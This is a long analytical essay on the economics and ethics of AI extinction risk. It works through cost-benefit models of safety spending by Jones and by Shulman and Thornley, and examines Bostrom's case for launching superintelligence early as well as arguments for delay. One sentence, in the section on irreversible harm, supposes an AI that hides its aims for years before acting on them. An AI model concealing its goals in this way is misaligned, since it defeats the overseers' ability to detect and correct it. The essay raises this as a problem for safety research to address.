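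A more modest proposal is to ignore very small probabilities when they are little more than guesses. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends rounding down on grounds of this kind. A reader commenting on *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* contrasts asteroid tracking with AI safety. If astronomers could show from long observation that a new tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, the reader would accept that figure. In the reader's view, no comparable evidence could show that an AI safety project had a 1 in 50 billion chance of success. The true figure might be a thousand times lower, or the project might slightly increase the danger by making AI more capable.

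This seems to be the best argument for ignoring the most extreme calculations. It doesn't require an exact threshold, and it doesn't dismiss small risks that people can measure. But it applies to the chance that a particular project would succeed, and gives no reason to think that the risk of extinction is itself tiny.

### Small risks and small contributions

The charge of Pascalian reasoning can mean either that a catastrophe is very unlikely or that one person has almost no chance of preventing it, even if it is fairly likely. Richards and colleagues mean the first, but much of the philosophical debate is about the second.

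In the malaria example, a billion dollars had to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 41,000. A donor who gave $5,000 of it would lower the risk by about 1 in 8.2 billion. A donor who ignored such small chances would keep the money, and if all 200,000 donors did the same, nobody would fund a project that was worth funding. It is sensible to judge the project as a whole and then ask whether one's share of the cost is worth one's share of the result.

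Aviation already takes small probabilities seriously. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. A pilot who skipped one training session would probably never need what it covered. Passengers still want pilots to train, and nobody considers that training a case of Pascal's mugging.

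Such examples show less than some people think, however. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that wearing a seatbelt on one journey averts only a tiny risk, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. People may wear seatbelts because of the larger figure. Wearing one is also a small sacrifice, so the habit doesn't show that people should make large sacrifices at odds of one in a million.

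A 1 per cent chance of extinction is too high to dismiss as a case of Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action because of a tiny probability of an enormous outcome. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposes one in a million as a cautious boundary, above which people should not worry about this. A 1 per cent chance is 10,000 times that, and implies an expected 82 million deaths among people now alive. Someone who accepts the 1 per cent figure can still doubt that any available measure would reduce the danger.

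People tend to dismiss risks of that size. Wilkinson cites experiments in which some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss, and many considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People can evidently feel that a danger is too unlikely to matter when its probability is still well above the level they could reasonably ignore.

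### If the risk were one in a million

Suppose instead that the true chance of extinction by AI is one in a million. Removing it completely would save 8,200 of the people now alive on average. Malaria charities could save as many for $41 million, at $5,000 each. A billion dollars would then do far more good spent on malaria than it would by removing the AI risk completely. The skeptic would be right about priorities without having to ignore small probabilities.

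That conclusion depends on counting only people who are alive now. If 10¹⁶ future people count too, a billion dollars that removed 1 per cent of the one-in-a-million risk would save 100 million lives on average, 500 times as many as the malaria charities would save with the same money. The skeptic could give less weight to people who may never exist, but many philosophers would object.

It may be easier to doubt that anyone could know the money would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100 million. A project that raised the probability by the same amount would result in the loss of 100 million lives on average. Without evidence that a project is more likely to help than to harm, the number of future people gives no reason to fund it. This doubt is weaker for measures that clearly make an accident less likely, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

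### Precautionary rules

Some people would prefer a rule that does not depend on probabilities. The best known is the precautionary principle, which appears in many international treaties. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, summarises it roughly as the claim that when an activity can lead to a catastrophe for human health or the environment, people should take measures to prevent it, even if science has not fully established how the activity would cause the harm. On a strict reading, the mere possibility of extinction would justify stopping the development of advanced AI.

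But the strict reading, which requires a government to prevent every possible catastrophe, forbids both continuing AI development and stopping it. Stopping could also lead to a catastrophe, for example if AI would have helped to develop a vaccine against a lethal pandemic.

Defenders of the principle can avoid this by excluding negligible risks, but then they need a threshold, which brings its own difficulties. Requiring a certain amount of evidence before the principle applies seems more workable, and it would let a government treat a danger that researchers have partly observed differently from one that somebody has only imagined. But the government would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and requiring strong evidence could delay action on AI until it was too late to prevent a catastrophe.

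## How much spending on the risk is worth its cost

Governments regularly decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death, for example when they set safety rules for cars. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a society will pay to prevent one expected death. They estimate it from surveys or from people's behavior, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, which is roughly the figure the agencies use.

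At that rate, escaping a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000). In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) argues from such figures that the United States should spend far more on preventing an AI catastrophe, even if it gives no weight to future generations. He compares the danger with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent and led Americans to reduce economic activity by nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Jones was at Stanford when he wrote the paper and has since joined an AI company, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*.

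### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical American who divides an income, y, between consumption, c, and mitigation, x. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline case, everyone faces a single risk of extinction, δ(x), which is lower the more people have spent. If they survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value of V. They choose x to make this sum as large as possible:

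u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction people get from consumption, and β discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. They should keep spending on mitigation until the last dollar would do them equal good either way:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the future it protects.

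To find the answer, Jones needs to know how the risk responds to money. He assumes this relationship:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. Nobody has measured α, which determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets it by asking what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem.

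| | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no mitigation (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption. A typical 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces this to roughly 120 years. He also assumes that giving up a dollar hurts more as consumption falls. Putting the baseline figures into the first-order condition gives an equation for s, the share of GDP to spend:

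e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 × (1 − s)²

Both sides are close to 3 when s is 0.158. Jones therefore concludes that the country should spend 15.8 per cent of its GDP on mitigation every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. With GDP at about $31 trillion, that is $4.9 trillion a year.

The result changes a lot with the inputs. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best level of spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP, and if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9 per cent. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, it rises to 29.5 per cent.

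Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones drew them at random 10 million times from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs at zero fell to 12.8 per cent. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 33.1 per cent is not the actual probability that spending on mitigation is wasted.

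### When the best amount is nothing

Jones gives a simple approximate condition for when people should spend nothing:

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the value, in years of GDP, of removing all the removable risk. In the baseline it is half of 1 per cent of 120, or 0.6 years of GDP. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the limit of 1. It would fall below 1 if the initial risk were less than a third of 1 per cent, or less than about a quarter of 1 per cent without the approximation.

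Some respectable estimates are below that. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent covers the period to 2100, which is about 0.05 per cent per decade if the risk is the same in every decade. A skeptic who accepts this estimate and Jones's other baseline figures can use Jones's model to argue for spending nothing.

A skeptic can think the danger is large and still conclude that the best amount to spend is zero. This would be so if the risk were 5 per cent but spending a whole year's GDP would remove only 3 per cent of the removable part. Whether any spending is worthwhile depends on the risk multiplied by the share of it that money can remove and by how effective the money is. Dividing the estimate of what safety research can achieve by five therefore has about the same effect as dividing the risk by five. Repeated surveys have collected researchers' estimates of the probability of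 disaster, but Jones had no comparable evidence about how much of that risk money could remove.

### A mismatch in the arithmetic

The thresholds above also seem to rest on a mistake. In slides from August 2025, Jones described the baseline more plainly, saying that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American, but a year's GDP costs each of them $86,000, more than three times as much. Yet Jones's solution is to spend even more. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years would cost each American about $136,000, for a reduction worth about $33,000.

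The cause appears to be that Jones measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption. He therefore counts ten years of spending towards lowering the risk but only one year as a cost. If both are measured in years, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, leaving only effectiveness multiplied by willingness to pay. That product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is below 1, so under Jones's baseline assumptions the best amount to spend is zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were at least about 2.4 per cent, and the best amount would also be zero in most of his simulations.

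This is a serious problem for the figure of 15.8 per cent, but it doesn't show that AI safety is a bad buy. Earlier in the paper, Jones makes a simpler calculation, in which raising spending by 1 per cent lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level. The best total is then:

0.01 × 1% × $10 million = $1,000 per person

Jones presents this as 1.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over ten years, it is $100 a year for each American, or about $33 billion a year for the country, roughly 0.1 per cent of GDP.

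The two calculations give such different answers because they use different guesses about how much the first dollars achieve. In the full model, even the first dollar achieves rather little, while in the simpler one the first dollars achieve a great deal and the returns then fall quickly. The simpler model's pattern seems more plausible for a young field of research, where a few good people and some computing power might make a big difference, but it is still a guess.

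Jones also counts only the benefit to the people who pay. If spending a year of American GDP lowered the risk by a quarter of a percentage point for all 8.2 billion people on Earth, it would save 20.5 million lives on average, at about $1.5 million each. An American government that valued foreign lives even a fifth as much as American ones might find the spending worthwhile.

### What the money would buy

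Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's paper at a conference. His slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, compare the simple calculation's result of $1,000 a person with the full model's 16 per cent of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. He praised the paper as "admirably bold" but questioned most of its inputs.

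One doubt is about the comparison with Covid. People could see who was dying of the disease, and the cost of fighting it was clear. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari suggests comparing AI with climate change as well, since climate trends are easier to predict and the disasters are more concrete. He puts American spending to prevent climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, well below what Jones recommends for AI. But neither comparison is strong evidence of the right amount to spend, because a country may spend too much or too little on a danger. Jones himself says there is little sense that the 4 per cent spent on Covid was the right amount.

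Lashkari also distrusts the surveys of AI researchers that Jones cites, partly because people exaggerate dangers that come easily to mind. He quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, who objects that people already worried about existential risk funded and worded the best-known survey. Jones's estimate is less exposed to this criticism because his baseline of 1 per cent is well below the survey medians of 5 and 10 per cent. But the researchers' estimates also included outcomes in which people survive without power. Jones calculates the cost of the disaster as though everyone would die, and the value of a statistical life doesn't measure what people would pay to avoid losing control.

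The most damaging criticism is that it is unclear what the money would buy. When an agency pays for crash barriers, engineers can estimate how many deaths each barrier prevents. Jones's effectiveness figure is not an estimate for any particular programme, and he ends his slides by asking what effective mitigation would look like. He mentions slowing AI development while investing in safety research, and concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medicine.

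Both suggestions would affect how AI develops, and Lashkari notes that so would most of the proposals in a well-known 2024 article by Bengio and colleagues. In Jones's model, people can spend money on safety without changing how fast their income from AI grows. If the only effective way to make AI safer is to slow it down, people also have to wait longer for its benefits, and Jones's equation leaves out the loss from that delay.

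An AI company may be able to remove some of the risk without delaying new capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between safety research, customers and research that makes AI more capable. If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. Gan assumed that developing AI at full speed carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduced that chance to 14 per cent. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point.

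So more safety may not require slower progress, although customers would get worse service. Gan's result, like Jones's, depends on an assumption about how much safety research achieves. Cutting the risk from 25 to 14 per cent removes more than two-fifths of it, and a skeptic could reasonably ask for evidence that any amount of computing power would do that.

Some of Lashkari's points count against the skeptic. Jones treats the risk as a known probability, but nobody knows it. One approach is to plan for the highest probability that seems plausible. Someone who could not rule out 10 per cent would then spend much more than someone who assumed 1 per cent. Lashkari also mentions non-fatal disasters that Jones leaves out, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of political power. But people will learn more about the danger as AI develops, so a government doesn't have to commit now to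 ten years of spending at a fixed rate.

### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue more concretely in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, starting from a list of things a government could buy. They object that appeals to the huge number of possible future people would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept. They think the American government should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if it counts only the benefits to its own living citizens.

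Their list covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

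1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion.

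The package therefore passes the test comfortably, even under deliberately harsh assumptions. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The measures would also prevent smaller disasters, which the calculation does not include.

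However, very little of this money is for AI. Shulman and Thornley's individual items add up to about $320 billion, of which up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for pandemics, where the case is easier to make. They point out that a pandemic as bad as Covid seems to occur about once a century, and that preventing a fifth of such pandemics would pay for the whole pandemic programme. A skeptic about AI risk could accept this argument for the pandemic spending and still reject the spending on AI.

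On the same harsh assumptions, that $10 billion would be worth spending only if it lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is impossible if the whole risk from AI over the decade is one in a million. If the risk is 1 per cent, the money would have to remove about a 650th of it. That may seem easy, but whether the money would do so depends on how much the first dollars spent reduce the risk. On the curve in Jones's full model, $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in 900,000.

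Shulman and Thornley support their estimate of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to picture many worlds that match what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that "a low bar", and for the package as a whole it may well be. But the thought experiment only restates their judgement about the package's effectiveness and gives no evidence for it.

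### What people spend now

The best figures for current spending come from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation, the largest donor in the field, committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Other donors probably bring the philanthropic total for 2026 to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion.

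Donations for work on existential risk have grown so quickly that older complaints about the amounts are out of date. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, argued that activists had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, which found that a small circle of donors had given a total of more than $1 billion to work on existential risk. The foundation of one of those donors now expects to give about that much in a single year.

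Identifiable public spending is much smaller than philanthropic spending. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund, had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for some 60 projects in eight countries. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in US National Science Foundation grants for safety research. Governments also pay staff to test AI models, so their full spending is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to match the philanthropists'.

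AI companies probably spend a good deal on safety, but they publish little about it. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a lower share for staff. A business intelligence firm found that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 per cent, worked full time on safety. The first three companies said the estimate was too low but declined to give their own, and Anthropic added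 that many jobs outside its safety teams include safety work.

Spending on AI itself is far larger. The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that investment in AI models and their infrastructure will reach $769 billion in 2026, up from $145 billion in 2025. Mint's *Who's really making money from the AI boom?* cites a broader estimate from the research firm Gartner, which puts worldwide spending on AI at $2.52 trillion. Even $2 billion in philanthropy is about a quarter of 1 per cent of McKinsey's figure.

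Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and he suggests at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In his slides he called $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". With the units corrected, his full model supports neither figure at baseline. His simpler calculation produces $33 billion a year, which is still more than 15 times what philanthropists give.

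Companies are unlikely to make up the difference by themselves. Jones describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all slowed down, but none gains by slowing down alone. He suggests taxing the chips that AI runs on and using the revenue to fund safety research.

### What else the money could buy

The skeptic's complaint is strongest against philanthropy, because the same people fund the alternatives. Coefficient Giving has also promised $1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends malaria charities. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion this year (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). A billion dollars moved from AI safety to the best of those charities could save perhaps 200,000 lives.

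An American government agency will pay about $10 million to prevent one death, while a malaria charity can prevent one for about $5,000. An AI safety programme that saved lives at $1.5 million each would easily meet the agency's standard, even though it would cost 300 times as much per life as the charity. Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, can therefore be right that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes, even if a skeptic is right that a donor should give to malaria charities instead. A government that refused to fund AI safety would be much more likely to spend the money on other domestic programmes than on mosquito nets in Africa.

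AI safety is also probably not taking much money from global health at present. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, so AI safety received about a third. The foundation is expanding its work on both AI safety and global health this year, and says it is limited mainly by staff time, not money.

That is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about malaria, but it weakens the case for giving much more to AI safety right away. If there are too few people to choose good projects or run them, the next billion dollars will achieve less than the last. Coefficient Giving, however, argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

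According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection, made in September, depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and Anthropic has since done so. If donors gave a tenth of the new money to AI safety, philanthropic funding for the field would roughly triple, and they would still have $36 billion a year for everything else.

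Corporate spending has a different opportunity cost. If Anthropic stopped using 6 per cent of its research computing power for safety, it would presumably use it to make its models more capable or to serve more customers, not to fund malaria charities. Skeptics who put AI's benefits first can fairly count the safety spending as a loss, but those who want the money spent on present harms can't assume that any of it would have gone there.

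Current spending on AI safety is a heavy cost only when compared with the very best charities. Next to public budgets or investment in AI, it is too small to make opportunity cost a strong objection. The objection would be strong if any government followed Jones's baseline and spent $4.9 trillion a year, but none has come close.

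## What is lost if AI is slowed down

Slowing AI down would delay the medicines, growth and discoveries that depend on it. Andreessen argued in 2023 that some people whom AI could have saved would die during the delay. Vermeer, of RAND, takes the milder view that AI's benefits are too valuable to give up over a danger as uncertain as extinction.

Andreessen's claim counts against any delay, however short. Someone who agreed with Vermeer could still favour waiting a few years for a safer system, because Vermeer's claim counts only against giving AI up. Receiving a benefit late is usually a much smaller loss than never receiving it, so it matters whether a calculation weighs going ahead against a delay or against giving AI up.

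### How much risk faster growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his main model, adopting AI permanently raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. The alternative is never to adopt it.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so well-being can never rise above a ceiling. This table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case:

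| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent because Jones places a high value on life today. He assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. On the scale this implies, death scores 0, a year of life today scores 6 and a year with unlimited wealth scores 7. Someone offered a gamble between unlimited wealth and death should therefore refuse if the chance of death is more than one in seven, or 14.3 per cent. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually deliver half of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

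This ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Discounting the future at 1 per cent a year reduces those figures to 50 and 67 years, and people could accept a 25 per cent risk for that gain alone. So the case for taking a large risk rests much more on medicine than on wealth, unless the value of extra consumption falls very slowly as people get richer.

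The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is below every figure in the table, so a skeptic who accepts it should adopt AI in all of Jones's cases. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should adopt AI only if γ is close to 1 or AI also makes people live longer. Jones deliberately chose a generous growth figure of 10 per cent, and he does not claim to have settled whether anyone should shut AI down.

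His results are also sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler version, people choose how long to run an AI that brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year it runs. If γ is 1, they should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should not run it at all.

### Bostrom's case for launching

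Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the medical argument in a more extreme form. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too. In his simplest case, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they would live for another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer life on average than never launching when:

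(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

Even if success added only 20 years to people's lives, launching would be better at any risk below a third.

This argument does not depend on the skeptic's first premise, that extinction is very unlikely. Bostrom would accept a risk that horrifies most people who worry about AI, even if he agreed with them about its size. But the argument does assume an AI powerful enough to defeat ageing. A skeptic who thinks AI will never become powerful enough to threaten everyone will find it hard to argue that caution would forfeit 1,400 years of life. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to be dangerous in the same world where it brings enormous gains.

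The 97 per cent figure also assumes that 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, which he treats as a medium rate, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44 per cent. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as it is now, the limit would rise to 72 per cent.

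### How long the wait should be

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make AI safer. In this model each person has a yearly chance of dying, m₀, of 1 in 40 before the launch and m₁, of 1 in 1,400, after a successful one. The risk from the launch starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate, r. The best time to wait is:

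t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. Some results are:

| Risk if launched now | Research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If research reduces the risk slowly, waiting is worthwhile only when the risk is high, and if progress is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary. But under the model, the best time to launch can come while the danger is still great. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk a year, waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19 per cent, because the loss from another year of ordinary deaths would outweigh the benefit of another year of research.

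That stopping point seems much too high even on Bostrom's own terms. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of the world's population, but in the model 2.5 per cent of people die each year. A constant 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many of the deaths in the first few years, which makes a short delay look about three times as harmful as it would be. At today's death rate, the stopping point would be a risk of about 6 per cent. The error matters less for delays of several decades, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

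Bostrom's more detailed models distinguish the time before anyone can build the system from a pause between building it and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly and use its abilities to help them. The best plan is often to pause at that point for a few months or years. It can even make sense to speed up before then to reach this productive period sooner, a combination Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

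Bostrom also models safety tests whose results are uncertain. In that case, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing works out better for people than fixing a date in advance. But this only helps if whoever controls the system is willing to let a failed test delay the launch. Bostrom says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, apart from the question of whether governments could enforce one.

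Slowing AI down may also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development can lower the total risk of catastrophe, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and becomes rich enough to spend more on safety. But their result applies to speeding up all technology equally. A race that improves AI's abilities faster than anyone can make them safe would not have the same advantage.

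### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. This is surprising, because much of his earlier work is about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Counting 10¹⁶ future people would make a one-year delay worthwhile even if it lowered the risk of extinction by only one in a million. People can care whether humanity continues after they die without accepting that calculation, but Bostrom's model gives that concern no weight.

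Giving future generations more weight does not always favour caution, though. When Jones lowered his discount rate, with γ at 2, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. When he assumed that AI would also halve the death rate, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. Much of that increase comes from a larger population, because people live longer but have children at the same rate. Someone who sees no value in adding people to the world would have little reason to accept that increase.

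An average over existing people also hides how the years are distributed. Bostrom's simplest calculation would justify killing 97 per cent of humanity if the other 3 per cent could then live for 1,400 years each, because 0.03 × 1,400 is 42 years per person, two more than people have now. Deliberate killing is worse than imposing a risk that everyone shares, but it would leave about 246 million survivors in this case, while a failed launch would leave none. Jones's model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree.

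The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks anyone about to take such a risk should first get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

That last claim is a guess about what people would say, but the point about consent seems right. Even if the average person would gain from a gamble, a company is not entitled to take it for everyone. However, delay also imposes deaths on people who have not agreed to it. As Bostrom points out, people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Häggström's vote would let a healthy majority decide for them, although they could vote too.

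Bostrom's calculation also omits most of what people fear from a permanent loss of control. He suggests that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher than 97 per cent, perhaps 100 per cent, because such a system might not kill everyone. If the survivors could never again choose their own government, his calculation would count that as a loss only if their lives were shorter or less pleasant.

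Häggström worries that policymakers will use Bostrom's paper as a guide, while Bostrom presents it as an account of what follows from one set of values. Governments give living citizens far more weight than people who might exist in a million years, so it is useful to know what such values imply, but those values are too narrow to settle whether to launch.

### When harm cannot be undone

Economists have a standard argument for adopting a technology slowly if its harms might be irreversible. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses, in which case some of the industries that adopted it cannot stop using it. The longer nothing goes wrong, the more confident people become that nothing will, so they should begin with the least dangerous uses and extend the technology gradually.

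In one example, people start out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, they should lower that chance to about 8 per cent. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring AI to every industry if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

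Surprisingly, a more productive technology should spread more slowly. This is because a more powerful AI would also do more damage, while a short delay makes little difference to a society that expects rapid growth far into the future. Andreessen instead assumes that greater benefits give people more reason to hurry.

But the households in this model never die, so nobody misses the benefits by waiting. In Bostrom's model people die every year, which is why he favours much shorter delays. The comparison suggests that waiting does little harm if AI mainly makes people richer, and much more if it would save their lives. The disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's example does damage worth one to five times the output of each affected industry, rather than causing extinction, so their 40 to 60 years are not an estimate of how long to delay superintelligence.

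Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger just as time passes. Gans (2024) replies that if people learn about harms by using AI, adopting it faster can reveal problems sooner, especially if they can reverse the decision to adopt it. AISI learned a great deal about Mythos 5 by running it, but an AI that concealed its aims might cause no visible problems for many years before acting on them. To reduce that danger, researchers would have to use a delay to find ways to detect such an AI.

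### Waiting until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made a detailed proposal for delay in *AI 2040*. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI research and inspect each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios (*First look*) that the aim is for development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

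AI would continue to bring benefits during the plan's ten-year slowdown. In the mid-2030s, developers would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and people would use those systems for medicine, industry and safety research. In the scenario, GDP is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. Governments later cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend paid from the proceeds.

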